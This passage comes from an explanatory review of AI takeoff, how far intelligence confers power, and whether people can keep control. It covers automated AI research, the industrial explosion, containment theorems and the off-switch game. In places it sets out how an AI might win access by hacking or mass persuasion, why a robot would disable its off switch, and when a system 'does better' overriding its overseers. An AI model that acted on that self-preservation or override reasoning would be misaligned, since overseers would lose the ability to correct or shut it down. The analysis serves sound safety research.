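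To see whether it does, they compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. They assume AI gave engineers no clear benefit when the earlier model came out. In April 2026 Anthropic staff reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain spread over 16 points is about 9% a point, so the loop falls short of the threshold.

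Several of these inputs are guesses. Cunningham and colleagues say there is almost no evidence on how much research effort a point adds, and they think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. That figure comes from a survey about Claude Mythos Preview, a different model from the one whose score they use. They get an r of 1 by assuming that algorithmic efficiency and research inputs both triple each year, without knowing how laboratories divide their spending between staff and chips. They also cite a newer estimate that efficiency grows tenfold a year. If so, and if inputs still triple, r would be about 2.1 and the threshold about 7%, below the estimated 9% gain per point. If the true productivity gain were twofold, each point would add only about 4%, and the loop would fail both tests.

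The 9% is also an average over a period in which AI was becoming more useful. If the gain per point had risen steadily from zero, the gain from the latest points would be about twice the average, above the 15% threshold. Nobody has measured whether this happened. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop is probably not self-sustaining yet but is getting stronger, and their numbers do not support a firmer conclusion.

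### Can AI labour replace experiments?

If AI becomes as good at research as the best people, there will be no shortage of research labour. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI alone can generate about 10 trillion tokens (pieces of text) each day, and that a model working on a research task for up to eight hours uses about 500,000. That is the equivalent of about 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten, if expert-level systems need as much computing power to run as today's. But these AI researchers would need chips to test their ideas, and the supply of chips cannot grow nearly as fast.

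How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. Suppose labour and computing power matter equally in a laboratory, and it gets 100 times the labour but no more chips. At an elasticity of 2, its research effort rises about 30-fold. At 0.5, it doesn't quite double, and no amount of extra labour would take it beyond double. There is a limit of this kind whenever the elasticity is below 1.

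Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure this elasticity with data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They looked at how much more computing power per employee the companies used as it became cheaper relative to wages. The first version of their model gave an elasticity of 2.58, which would make a software-driven explosion plausible. The second gave −0.10, which is impossible in the model but statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra labour is useless without extra experiments.

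The two versions give different results because they measure computing power differently. The first counts raw computing power, whose price fell sharply relative to wages. The companies bought so much more of it that its share of their spending rose, as happens when a company can replace people with chips. The second counts how many experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models. Those models grew so quickly that each experiment became more expensive relative to wages. The companies still spent a growing share of their budgets on these experiments, which suggests that researchers could not do without them.

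The data cannot settle which version is right. They contain only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and hardly any information about how much computing power went to research. Whitfill and Wu relied on a report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research computing as on training in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company and year. As a result, the number of large experiments a company could run never changes in their data. Once the second version controls for training compute, the remaining variation in compute per employee comes only from the number of employees, so its estimate of about zero is weak evidence. The first version's result also depends on how the price of computing power is calculated. With a different method, its elasticity falls to 0.89, below the dividing line.

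The underlying question is whether small experiments can show what will work in large models. Researchers can already extrapolate from very small scales to some extent, and Chan and colleagues think AI might find ways to do it better. More efficient algorithms alone would not remove the problem, because they reduce the computing power needed for experiments and for full-scale training in the same proportion. There is also evidence that algorithmic progress depends on scale. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms for initial training cut the computing power needed by a factor of about 2.5 a year for the largest models but only 1.5 for small ones. With a fixed stock of chips, AI researchers might therefore discover better algorithms that nobody has enough computing power to use.

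### What the laboratories report

The companies have better data than anyone outside, but each publishes different figures, and none of them directly measures the speed of progress.

| Company | Measure | Change | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Share of approved code written by AI | Low single digits to over 80% | January 2025 to May 2026 |
| Anthropic | Code merged per engineer per day | About 8-fold increase | 2024 to the second quarter of 2026 |
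| Anthropic | Share of comparisons in which Claude made a better research decision than a person | 50% to 64% | 2025 models to April 2026 |
| Anthropic | Share of research and development done by AI with only high-level supervision | 1% to 26% | March to August 2026 |
| OpenAI | Share of research computing used to run coding models internally | 100-fold increase | Six months to July 2026 |

The 26% figure comes closest to what the models need. As Tadepalli describes it, Anthropic sorted its model research into 378 kinds of task, weighted each by the staff time spent on it, and rated how far AI had automated it. Anthropic published only the totals, so nobody outside the company can check the ratings or see which tasks remain to be automated.

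Automating a large share of the work can have only a modest effect on speed. If AI did 26% of the work in no time at all and everything else took as long as before, research would be about 1.35 times as fast. To double the pace this way, AI would have to do 50% of the work. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Anthropic has already run into this limit, with Claude producing code so quickly that human review has become the main constraint.

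Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain in productivity, or "uplift", but the company estimated that doubling the pace of AI progress would need "uplift roughly an order of magnitude larger than what we observe". *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, an article from the AI safety group Redwood Research, questions whether the fourfold gain is real but estimates that a doubling would need only about fivefold uplift, if uplift means that researchers work that many times faster. A forecasting model from the AI Futures Project implies about eightfold. If the Redwood estimate is right, a real fourfold gain would already have brought AI progress close to twice its normal speed.

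Figures from outside the laboratories are lower. Technical workers whom METR surveyed in early 2026 reported that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. Todd similarly argues in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that AI has made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not by enough to cause a large acceleration. He thinks the clearest sign of acceleration would be an upward bend in benchmark results. The research organisation Epoch does see a faster trend in scores on its index, but it began in early 2024, about a year before Anthropic released its coding agent.

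GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, a summary of the paper by Chan and colleagues, reports that OpenAI's systems routinely complete research tasks that would take the company's staff days. The paper itself notes that GPT-6 still fails some debugging tasks that experienced OpenAI researchers can finish in hours or days. In *When AI Builds AI*, researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology warn that public knowledge of this kind depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases. They think it may be hard to detect an intelligence explosion in advance or to rule one out.

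### Forecasts of a sharp acceleration

In August 2025 METR published a pilot study in which AI experts and superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting events, estimated the probability that the growth rate of effective compute (computing power multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) would triple by 2029. The experts' median estimate was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%. This is a much milder acceleration than the tenfold speed-up in Chan and colleagues' scenario. But the forecasters answered before most of the automation in the table had happened, and they might give higher figures now.

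In May 2026, Clark gave a much higher probability, 60%, to a different event, the existence by the end of 2028 of "an AI system powerful enough that it could autonomously build its own successor". This is a forecast of automation, which would not necessarily lead to acceleration. As a co-founder of Anthropic, Clark has seen evidence that outsiders have not, but he also has a stake in the company's success.

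Chan and colleagues extrapolate instead from METR's time horizon. If it keeps doubling about every three months, as it has since 2024, then by mid-2028 AI systems will complete research projects that take people several months. At the earlier pace of a doubling about every seven months, they would reach that point years later. Chan and colleagues call such extrapolations tentative but think governments should take seriously the possibility of full automation within a few years.

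## How much power would greater intelligence bring?

Even a very fast takeoff would change little outside the laboratory unless the resulting systems could act on the world. Capability, or how well a system solves problems, is different from power, or how far it can change the world when people object. For example, a chess program can beat every grandmaster but has no power over them. Many arguments about superintelligence rest on the assumption that a system able to out-think people could also overpower them.

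### Numbers, speed, persuasion and hacking

One reason to expect greater intelligence to bring power is that a developer can run as many copies of a trained model as its chips allow. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse estimate that the total research effort of AI systems is growing about 25-fold a year, while the number of human researchers grows by 4% at most. If AI started with the equivalent of 100,000 expert researchers and grew at that rate, it would match the world's roughly ten million human researchers after about 17 months. The copies could also think faster than people, spend the equivalent of thousands of lifetimes on one problem and combine expertise from many fields.

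Approaching many people also makes persuasion more likely to succeed. Suppose one guard in a thousand would let a persuasive stranger through. A system no more persuasive than that stranger, but able to approach 5,000 guards at once, would have a better than 99% chance of getting past at least one.

Hacking is the most direct way to turn skill into access, and there is evidence from real systems. Besides the break-in at Hugging Face, LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* lists two 2026 incidents that came to light later, one at RubyGems, which distributes software packages, and one at an Australian government health portal. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was so good at hacking that the US government temporarily restricted its export days after its release. These cases show that AI can gain access nobody meant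 to give it, but not that it could break into a well-defended power grid.

### A century of technology in a decade

Inventions could bring power of a more lasting kind, such as new weapons. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that AI able to replace human researchers would probably cause a technology explosion, a large and sustained rise in the rate of technological progress. Their benchmark is a century's worth of progress, at the pace of the last hundred years, within ten years. To find out how much research this would take, they use Jones's equation, divided by A to give a growth rate:

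growth rate of technology = α S^λ A^(−β)

Here S is research effort across the whole economy, A is the level of technology and α is a constant. From historical data they take λ as 0.75 and β as 2.4, so that research effort growing at 4% a year produces technological growth of 1.25% a year. To make technology grow ten times as fast, research effort first has to jump 21.5-fold, because 21.5^0.75 is about 10. It then has to keep growing by 40% a year, because ideas get harder to find. After ten years it is about 620 times its original level:

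21.5 × 1.4^10 ≈ 620

MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI would supply far more than this. In their conservative scenario, where developers can no longer scale up training and no software feedback loop occurs, AI research effort still grows fivefold a year, or about ten-million-fold in a decade. The equation then yields more than 300 years of progress.

Research also needs laboratories, equipment and people to run experiments. MacAskill and Moorhouse give these a weight of 0.3 in their equation and thinking a weight of 0.7. If the supply of equipment never grows, their formula implies that thinking has to increase about 7,400-fold instead of 620-fold, and they allow for a 10,000-fold increase. That is still only a thousandth of the increase in their conservative scenario.

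The result depends heavily on how well thinking can substitute for equipment. MacAskill and Moorhouse's formula sets the elasticity of substitution at 1, so enough extra thought can always make up for a shortage of equipment. At an elasticity of 0.5, with the same weights, even unlimited thought multiplies research effort by only 3.3 and the pace of progress by about 2.5. They also consider a version in which extra researchers soon run out of work they can do in parallel. In that version, a ten-million-fold increase in research effort gives technological growth of 19.6% a year, slightly above the 15% that would count as a tenfold speed-up. They concede that the case for a speed-up that large is no longer clear once ideas also get harder to find.

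They still think a century of progress in a decade is more likely than not. AI could reuse old data, replace some experiments with simulations and spend the equivalent of millions of years designing the rest. They argue that average progress could be very fast even if medicine and particle physics stood still, provided that mathematics, computer science and computational biology advanced enough. This supports their estimate of average progress but is weaker evidence about power, since a century of progress in theoretical economics would probably give its owner less power than a decade of progress in missile defence.

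### Robots that build robots

Today, new factories are of little use without people to staff them. If AI could control robots well enough to do nearly all manual work, factories could make the robots that staff new factories, and output would compound. MacAskill and Moorhouse call this the industrial explosion. MacAskill and Tom Davidson divide it into three phases in *When will AI transform the physical world?* (2026), a podcast from Forethought, which researches the effects of advanced AI. First, AI directs human workers, then machines reproduce without human labour, and finally factories assemble products with atomic precision.

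Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving, uses the US government's input-output tables to estimate how fast an automated economy could grow. The 2017 tables record what each of 402 industries buys from every other. The entry for aluminium smelting, for example, covers the electricity, ore and machinery that smelters need. Binder replaces human workers with robots and chips, which the economy can manufacture like anything else, and calculates the maximum growth rate. He assumes no new technology and no superintelligence.

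| Estimate | Doubling time | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Binder, basic case | About 1 year | Nearly all output goes into further growth |
| Binder, with construction delays | Under 2 years | The same |
| Binder, half of output reinvested | 20 months | The rest supplies consumers |
| Binder, without fossil fuels | Closer to 2 years than 1 | Clean energy costs the same as today |
| MacAskill and Moorhouse, factories | About 2.5 years | A factory copies itself in 2 years, and three-quarters of factories are doing so |
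| MacAskill and Moorhouse, robots | About 6 months | Each robot works five people's hours, and all earnings buy more robots |

Davidson and MacAskill also discuss a case for doubling every week. The main evidence that this is physically possible is that fruit flies can double their combined weight in less than a week under ideal conditions. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that fruit flies don't face regulatory limits such as planning permission.

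The start would be much slower than the table suggests. In Binder's model of the transition, the economy takes several years to double, because it begins with few robots and too few of the machine tools that make them. Electricity generation doubles in about four years and again in another two. Physical resources would also matter eventually. By MacAskill and Moorhouse's figures, raising energy use 100-fold with solar panels covering 2% of the oceans would take about 20 billion tons of copper, three times the amount in known and suspected deposits. Miners would have to use much poorer ores, or engineers would have to find substitutes. Binder expects rising mining costs to slow growth only slightly, because mining accounts for about 1% of output.

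He is also unworried by jobs that robots can't do. If people still had to do one task in 20, they could move into it from the other 19, and production could grow 20-fold before it ran out of workers. His argument is weaker where he infers that an AI able to do every remote job could also operate a robot. Remote work does include tasks that need spatial reasoning and real-time control. But MacAskill and Moorhouse compared the general-purpose robots of 2025 to an extremely drunk person, and nobody has yet demonstrated robots with close to the general dexterity his calculation depends on.

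If Binder is right, greater intelligence would bring power by increasing output. With output doubling every year, a country with a two-year head start could produce four times as many weapons as its rival.

### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Sayash Kapoor reject this picture in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which transformed the world over decades while people stayed in charge. They separate the invention of AI methods, the development of products that use them, and the adoption of those products. Each takes time, and a sudden advance in methods need not speed up the other two. They estimate that adoption in safety-critical fields lags decades behind invention, because regulators and organisations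 limit the speed of change.

Narayanan and Kapoor consider superintelligence "incoherent as usually conceptualized". They predict that AI will become far more advanced than in 2025, but that people and organisations will keep control of it, and that controlling it will become a growing part of most jobs. According to dkalish's *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, their main disagreement with the superintelligence camp is over whether more capable models must also be more powerful. They think this depends on institutions and incentives, and that safety therefore does too.

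Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) later clarified, in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable. They plan to publish a book on the subject in 2027. Essays listed in their *At a glance* argue that no capability threshold will bring sudden effects and that AI agents cannot yet do open-ended AI research. The essay on AI research, from August 2026, relies on only two case studies. In *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, a July 2026 interview with Persuasion, Narayanan still expected the main effects to take decades and said that he was not an AI sceptic.

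Critics doubt that slow effects would make AI controllable. The essay *AI is Not Normal Technology* objects that Narayanan and Kapoor infer from AI's gradual impact that it is continuous with past technologies, and from that continuity that it is normal. AI's effects could be gradual at first and still become unprecedented. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer?* questions the comparison with the Industrial Revolution. When machines replaced muscle, people moved to mental work, and it is unclear what they would move to if machines replaced that too. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that people would specify what AI should do and control it, which assumes that people could still judge the results.

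These bottlenecks also apply mainly to people who want AI to be useful and reliable. A hospital has to satisfy regulators, train staff and change its procedures before AI can treat patients, while an intruder needs only one weakness in the hospital's computers. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) responds to a writer who accepts the economic argument but thinks that cyber and biological risks justify restrictions on what companies release. The paper favors making society more resilient, but acknowledges that governments have so far been reluctant to invest in resilience.

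### A model in which control matters most

Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, offers a more formal version of the case against. Hendrik Luuk, who works on machine learning at the drug company Pfizer, scores an agent's intelligence (I), knowledge (K) and control (C) from 0 to 1 and combines them into its impact:

impact = IKC + KC + C

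Control means what the agent can do with its permissions, tools and physical access. The term IKC stands for impact through discovery, KC for impact through the use of known procedures, and C for what authority achieves by itself. An ordinary ruler who inherits a police state can do enormous harm without much intelligence or knowledge. Archimedes was brilliant but could not have discovered relativity, because he lacked the next two thousand years of mathematics and observations.

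The formula equals C × (IK + K + 1), so control multiplies everything else. Raising intelligence from 0 to 1 increases impact by at most half. These results follow from how Luuk built the formula, which he calls an accounting device rather than a calibrated law, so they can't show that control matters more than intelligence.

His chain of conditions is more informative. It describes how a superintelligence could gain catastrophic supremacy fast, with each fast step taking between minutes and a couple of weeks:

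1. A superintelligent agent exists.
2. It either has the critical knowledge already or lacks it.
3. If it lacks that knowledge, it acquires it quickly.
4. It quickly turns the knowledge into control of something that can cause a catastrophe.
5. The knowledge and control together make it able to cause one.
6. It quickly uses that ability.

Even if one condition in the chain failed, a catastrophe could still happen by accident or more slowly. Luuk thinks the third condition usually fails when the agent needs new physical technology. A new drug takes days or weeks to synthesise, weeks or months to test for toxicity and years to put through clinical trials. Physicists predicted the Higgs boson in 1964 but did not detect it until 2012. If existing knowledge is enough, the outcome depends on the fourth condition.

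Luuk then simulated agents searching for useful discoveries among many useless ideas. A "regular" agent deliberately picks the best available idea 10% of the time and otherwise chooses at random, while a "superintelligent" one picks the best idea 90% of the time. Each test takes the same time for both agents, and tests in the physical scenarios take 100 times as long as those in the digital ones. Some scenarios add ten gates where the agent must wait for authorisation.

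| Scenario | Time, regular agent | Time, superintelligent agent | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital, no gates | 90 | 10.5 | 8.6 |
| Digital, ten gates | 146 | 51.5 | 2.8 |
| Physical, no gates | 8,753 | 979 | 8.9 |
| Physical, ten gates | 10,093 | 1,846 | 5.5 |

The gates slow the superintelligent agent most, because it wastes little time on anything else. In the digital scenario, the superintelligent agent takes about five times as long with gates as without, while the regular agent takes 1.6 times as long. But the superintelligent agent with gates still finishes well before the regular agent without them.

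The speed-up can't exceed a factor of 9, the ratio of 90% to 10%, but Luuk chose those percentages. Against an agent that picks the best idea 0.09% of the time, the ceiling would be 1,000. Intelligence in this model also means choosing well from a fixed list of ideas, so a smarter agent can't add ideas to the list or invent a faster test. Luuk acknowledges that better instruments could greatly speed up later experiments, although people would first have to build and validate them. MacAskill and Moorhouse rely on that possibility.

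A more important limitation is that the gates always open after a delay, and no agent can break through them or talk its way past. The simulation therefore assumes an answer to whether intelligence can win access. Luuk addresses that question separately and admits that his measures cannot intercept an agent that gets past the safeguards before anyone responds and then acts at once. He expects this mainly in purely digital settings, such as financial transfers at machine speed or changes to cloud systems by anyone with the right credentials. His remedy is to put "physics in the loop", for example with physical keys or rules requiring several people to approve an action.

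### Granted access and won access

If power depends on the access that people grant, governance should concentrate on access. Luuk recommends auditing what AI systems connected to infrastructure can do, requiring separate approval for critical actions, and limiting models to giving advice by default. These measures can work even against a very persuasive system. If two people must independently approve an action, and each would be fooled one time in a thousand, an attempt succeeds one time in a million. Over 5,000 attempts on different pairs, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 0.5%, compared with more than 99% when one person decides. The calculation fails if the same lie can fool both people or one stolen password can provide both approvals.

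If a system can use its intelligence to gain access, such limits are weaker, and it matters more which systems developers build and what those systems aim to do. Luuk accepts that if every complex system has a flaw leading to critical authority, and a superintelligence would find it, then alignment is the only safeguard left. He doubts this, because the superintelligence would also need the means to exploit the flaw before the defenders reacted. He also argues against relying on limits to intelligence, because nobody could reduce a running system's intelligence fast enough during a fast takeoff. That argument does not apply to deciding beforehand not to build the system.

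People would have strong reasons to give a superintelligence access, so it might not have to win much for itself. Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot replacing $30-an-hour labour around the clock would pay for itself in six weeks. He expects that if one country banned such robots, another would allow them and soon become much richer. Luuk warns that companies face commercial pressure to give AI systems more freedom to act and to remove approvals that slow them down. Limits on access would have to restrain both the systems and the owners who profit from lifting those limits.

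## Can people keep control of a system more capable than they are?

Limits on access work only while people can enforce them. A superintelligence would be better than its operators at planning, persuading people and finding flaws in software, so it isn't obvious that they could keep directing it, correcting it or shutting it down. Some researchers claim that a theorem of computer science proves they couldn't. Others argue that a system with almost any goal has a reason to stop people from switching it off. Designers might be able to build systems that don't meet the assumptions behind these arguments, but those systems would usually be less useful.

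### The containment theorem

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues gave the best-known impossibility proof in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021). They call a superintelligence containable if some strategy stops it from acting whenever there is reason to predict that it will harm people, and lets it act otherwise. Such a strategy needs a harm checker, a program that always correctly determines, in finite time, whether running any given program on a given input would harm anyone.

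In the 1930s Alan Turing proved that no program can do a job that looks easier, which is to take any program and input and report whether the program will eventually stop or run forever. This is the halting problem. Alfonseca and colleagues show that a harm checker could solve it:

1. Take any program T whose halting is in question.
2. Write a new program that runs T in isolation and then does something harmful.
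3. The new program reaches the harmful step only if T stops.
4. Run the harm checker on the new program. If the answer is "harmful", T stops, and if it is "harmless", T runs forever.

No program can solve the halting problem, so no program can perfectly check whether other programs will cause harm. Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends the result to every non-trivial question about what programs do. Alfonseca and colleagues add that people might not be able to tell when a superintelligence had arrived, because whether a program is superintelligent is such a question.

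The proof concerns programs in general. To apply it to a superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that the system can run any program and that its input, the state of the world, can be arbitrarily complex.

Researchers at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk disputed this step in *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021). The theorem rules out a single procedure that works for every program, but developers need to know about one particular program. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops is provably harmless. Similarly, no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but Pythagoras' theorem still has a proof. The researchers suggest that engineers could design an AI system never to run arbitrary programs as subroutines. They also point out that a person with pencil and paper could carry out any program, yet we don't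 conclude that people are unpredictable in principle.

An imperfect checker can also be useful. Suppose it lets a program run only when it has found a proof that the program is harmless. It will block many harmless programs, but if its definition of harm is right, it will never let a harmful one through. The theorem rules out only a checker that makes neither kind of mistake. Alfonseca and colleagues accept that approximate solutions exist and conclude that, at best, people would face "an arbitrarily small, yet positive, error rate", but all of those errors could be false alarms.

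Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated the proposal to build only systems that people can check. Engineers already do this for safety-critical software such as train scheduling. Alfonseca and colleagues reject it for superintelligence because they think a system restricted enough to verify could not help with epidemics, poverty or climate change. That may be true, but it is a judgement about usefulness, not part of the theorem. It is also far from obvious that finding a vaccine requires the ability to run any program for an unlimited time. If every subroutine has to stop after a trillion steps, people can know that it will stop without solving the halting problem.

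### Systems that always stop

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) develop this reply in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*. They agree that no method can check every possible AI system, but propose building systems from a finite set of parts and operations already proved safe. Any system built this way would also be provably safe.

Their simplest example is an ordinary neural network, which does a fixed amount of arithmetic and so always stops. If its input also has a fixed length, a checker could in principle try every input. But even a 100-bit input has about 1.3 × 10^30 possible values, and a machine that tested a billion billion of them every second would need about 40,000 years to try them all.

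Melo and colleagues therefore prefer a filter. A second program, the judge, examines each output as it appears, and if it rejects the output, the system returns a harmless default instead. This works for any model that always stops, and it needs no exhaustive search. The whole difficulty is then in writing the judge, because nobody knows how to write a program that recognises harmful outputs from a system that gives medical advice, let alone one that runs a company.

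Agents cause a further problem because they run a model in a loop, with each output affecting the next input. A judge that approves every step has not approved their combined result, and the loop might never end. Melo and colleagues want designers to guarantee that an agent always reaches a final state that it cannot leave, for instance by using a counter to stop it after a set number of steps. They would limit the final states to about 32 so that human specialists could study each one. With this guarantee, a computer could determine whether the agent is safe, but that might take impractically long, and the answer could be no. The title of the journal version, *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (2025), therefore overstates the result.

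AI companies do not build their systems like this. They train them on enormous quantities of data, which produces a mass of numbers that even the developers can't interpret. Andrea Miotti, founder of the campaign group ControlAI and a co-author of the taxonomy of doctrines by Amadori and colleagues, gives this in Persuasion as a main reason for his view that no technical solution is in sight. He cites an estimate by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that people understand perhaps 3% of what happens inside AI models. Miotti campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, but few researchers would dispute that the models are opaque. CSER's researchers also concede that complex programs may be very hard to predict in practice. The immediate obstacle to checking today's systems is how companies make them, rather than Turing's theorem.

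### Systems that change themselves

A proof of safety covers a system as it is now, but a superintelligence might rewrite itself. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, argues that this defeats Melo and colleagues' approach. He proves that no single algorithm can determine, for every self-modifying system that currently passes a safety test, whether its next version will pass. A system can be permanently certified only if its behaviour has stopped changing, and he no longer counts such a system as general.

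The proof applies Rice's theorem to a new property, staying safe after a modification. CSER's reply applies here too, because the result concerns arbitrary modifications. A developer could allow the system to make only those changes that come with a proof of safety, or pause it while people check each new version. Gumbau Mezquita discusses such measures and rightly regards them as sacrifices. Requiring proofs would exclude many improvements that are safe but hard to prove safe. If a new generation arrived every 11 days, as in the example of a minimum generation time above, pausing for a month to check each one would make progress nearly four times slower, and a rival that skipped the checks would soon be ahead.

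He also says that self-modifying systems are not necessarily unsafe. His theorem shows that people cannot guarantee their safety once and for all, which they cannot do for aircraft, medicines or governments either.

### Yampolskiy's broader case

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy thinks that the lack of a guarantee is enough to condemn the project. Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, defines the control problem as how humanity can stay safely in control while benefiting from a superior form of intelligence. People use "control" for several different relationships, which he illustrates with a passenger who tells a self-driving car to stop:

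| Type of control | What the car does |
|---|---|
| Explicit | Stops at once, even in the middle of a motorway |
| Implicit | Stops at the first safe place |
| Aligned | Infers that the passenger probably needs a toilet and drives to the next rest stop |
| Delegated | Doesn't wait for instructions and stops at a gym, because it judges that exercise would be good for the passenger |

Towards the bottom of the table, the car needs better judgement and the passenger decides less. A system that obeys literally can do great damage if an order is badly worded. If it always follows its own judgement instead, nobody controls it, however kind it is. Yampolskiy thinks that no point on the scale offers both safety and control.

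He puts the burden of proof on those who think advanced AI can be controlled. Researchers spend money and effort on control though no one has shown it is possible, whereas computer scientists normally check first whether a problem can be solved. He then concentrates on the worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, as a security engineer would. Finally, he argues that the best anyone can hope for is "safer" AI, and that partial safety is worthless when extinction is at stake.

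The burden-of-proof argument shows at most that the question is open. Yampolskiy himself quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who distinguishes a mathematical proof of impossibility from "I can't see any way to do that" and points out that a single counterexample disproves a claim about every possible design. Studying the worst case is a reasonable way to find out what complete safety would require. But if the worst case has no solution, people can still avoid building such a system, and Yampolskiy leaves the easier cases to future work.

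His last step depends on whether small risks add up. If a system had a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe every year, the chance of a catastrophe within a thousand years would be about 63%. If the risk started at 1% a year and halved every year as people learned more, the total would never exceed 2%, however long the system ran. Some people would refuse even a 2% risk of extinction, but a proof that perfect safety is impossible doesn't settle how much risk to accept.

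*Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* makes a related argument. It presents a proof, based on the theorems of Turing and Kurt Gödel, that any sufficiently expressive AI system will behave in ways that nobody can predict. People can sometimes control a system they can't predict, though. A weak player can't predict a strong chess program's moves, but she can predict that it will win, and she can turn it off.

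### The incentive to stay switched on

She can turn the chess program off because it does nothing to stop her. A more general system might try to. In 2008 Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist, argued that self-preservation would help a system achieve almost any goal. Stuart Russell, an AI researcher, gave the example of a robot that fetches coffee, which it can't do if it has been switched off. Instrumental convergence is the wider idea that systems with very different final goals would pursue many of the same intermediate ones, such as staying in operation and gaining resources.

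Suppose the robot has a 5% chance that someone will switch it off on the way. If it disables its switch first, its chance of delivering the coffee rises from 95% to 100%. It could do this without fearing death or being hostile to people. It needs only a goal that lies in the future, an understanding that being off would prevent it, and a way of affecting the switch whose drawbacks are smaller than the benefit of removing the 5% risk. The robot would therefore have a reason to resist even if nobody programmed it to want to survive, which some critics have said would be necessary. A better objection is that not every system has such a goal. A program that answers one question and then stops gains nothing from running tomorrow.

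*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) presents a simple mathematical model of the problem. A robot considering an action can take it without asking, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait while a person decides whether to allow it or switch the robot off. The robot aims to do what is best for the person but is unsure what that is.

Suppose the action is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2. If the robot acts alone, the expected value is

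0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4

If it switches itself off, the value is 0. If it defers to a person who always judges correctly, she allows the action when it is good and switches the robot off when it is bad, so the value is

0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8

When deferring is twice as good as acting, a robot that cares only about the person's interests leaves its off switch alone. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more generally that if the person judges perfectly, such a robot never loses by deferring to her. It strictly gains whenever it is unsure whether the action would be good or bad, because her decision gives it information it lacks.

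Real people make mistakes. Suppose she decides wrongly with probability e, whether the action is good or bad. She then blocks some good actions and allows some bad ones, and deferring is worth

0.8 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.2 × 20 × e = 8 − 12e

This falls below 4, the value of acting alone, once e exceeds one third. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate the point with a self-driving car that takes an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, where it would be irresponsible to give the toddler an off switch.

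### What happens as the gap grows

A more capable system would probably make fewer mistakes about what is good for people. With the same payoffs of +10 and −20, the error rate that it should tolerate in its overseer then shrinks quickly:

| Chance that the action is bad | Value of acting alone | Value of deferring to a perfect judge | Error rate above which deferring stops paying |
|---|---|---|---|
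| 20% | 4 | 8 | 33% |
| 5% | 8.5 | 9.5 | 9.5% |
| 1% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2.0% |
| 0.1% | 9.97 | 9.99 | 0.2% |

Meanwhile, the system's plans would become harder to judge, so people would probably make more mistakes. A person who is right 95% of the time is a good enough overseer for the systems in the first two rows, but not for those in the last two. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot that is certain what is good for a person defers to her only if she never makes a mistake.

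Delay has the same effect even when the judge is perfect. With a 1% chance that the action is bad, deferring gains only 0.2 on average, so if waiting for permission reduces the value of a good action by more than 2%, the system does better to act without asking.

People tend to notice large mistakes more easily than small ones, so using the same error rate for every decision is a little unfair to them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also model a person who errs mostly when little is at stake. With one setting of their formula, she wrongly blocks the good action 27% of the time but allows the bad one, where the stakes are twice as high, only 12% of the time. In the original example, deferring to her is worth about 5.4, compared with 4 for acting alone. A system can therefore do better by deferring to an overseer who is wrong about many minor things, as long as she reliably stops disasters.

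Designers could preserve the system's incentive to defer to people by making it less sure of itself than the evidence warrants. But it would then defer when it didn't need to, and so do less good. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that this loss grows faster when the system has more actions to choose from, as a superintelligence would. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), a follow-up, describes a fine balance in which too much certainty removes the incentive to defer and too much uncertainty makes the system useless.

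The model also makes optimistic assumptions. It covers a single decision, and the robot can learn what the person wants only from her choice. If it had another way to find out, it might disable the switch, learn what she wants, and then decide for itself. Most importantly, the robot wants what is best for her. A system with some other goal would have no reason to value her judgement.

In the model, if the system really is wrong only once in a thousand times and people are wrong once in ten, people are better off on average when it overrides them. But the figures in the table are the system's own estimates. An overconfident system that is actually wrong one time in five would override its overseers for the same reason, and people watching from outside could not easily tell the two systems apart.

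### Accepting correction regardless

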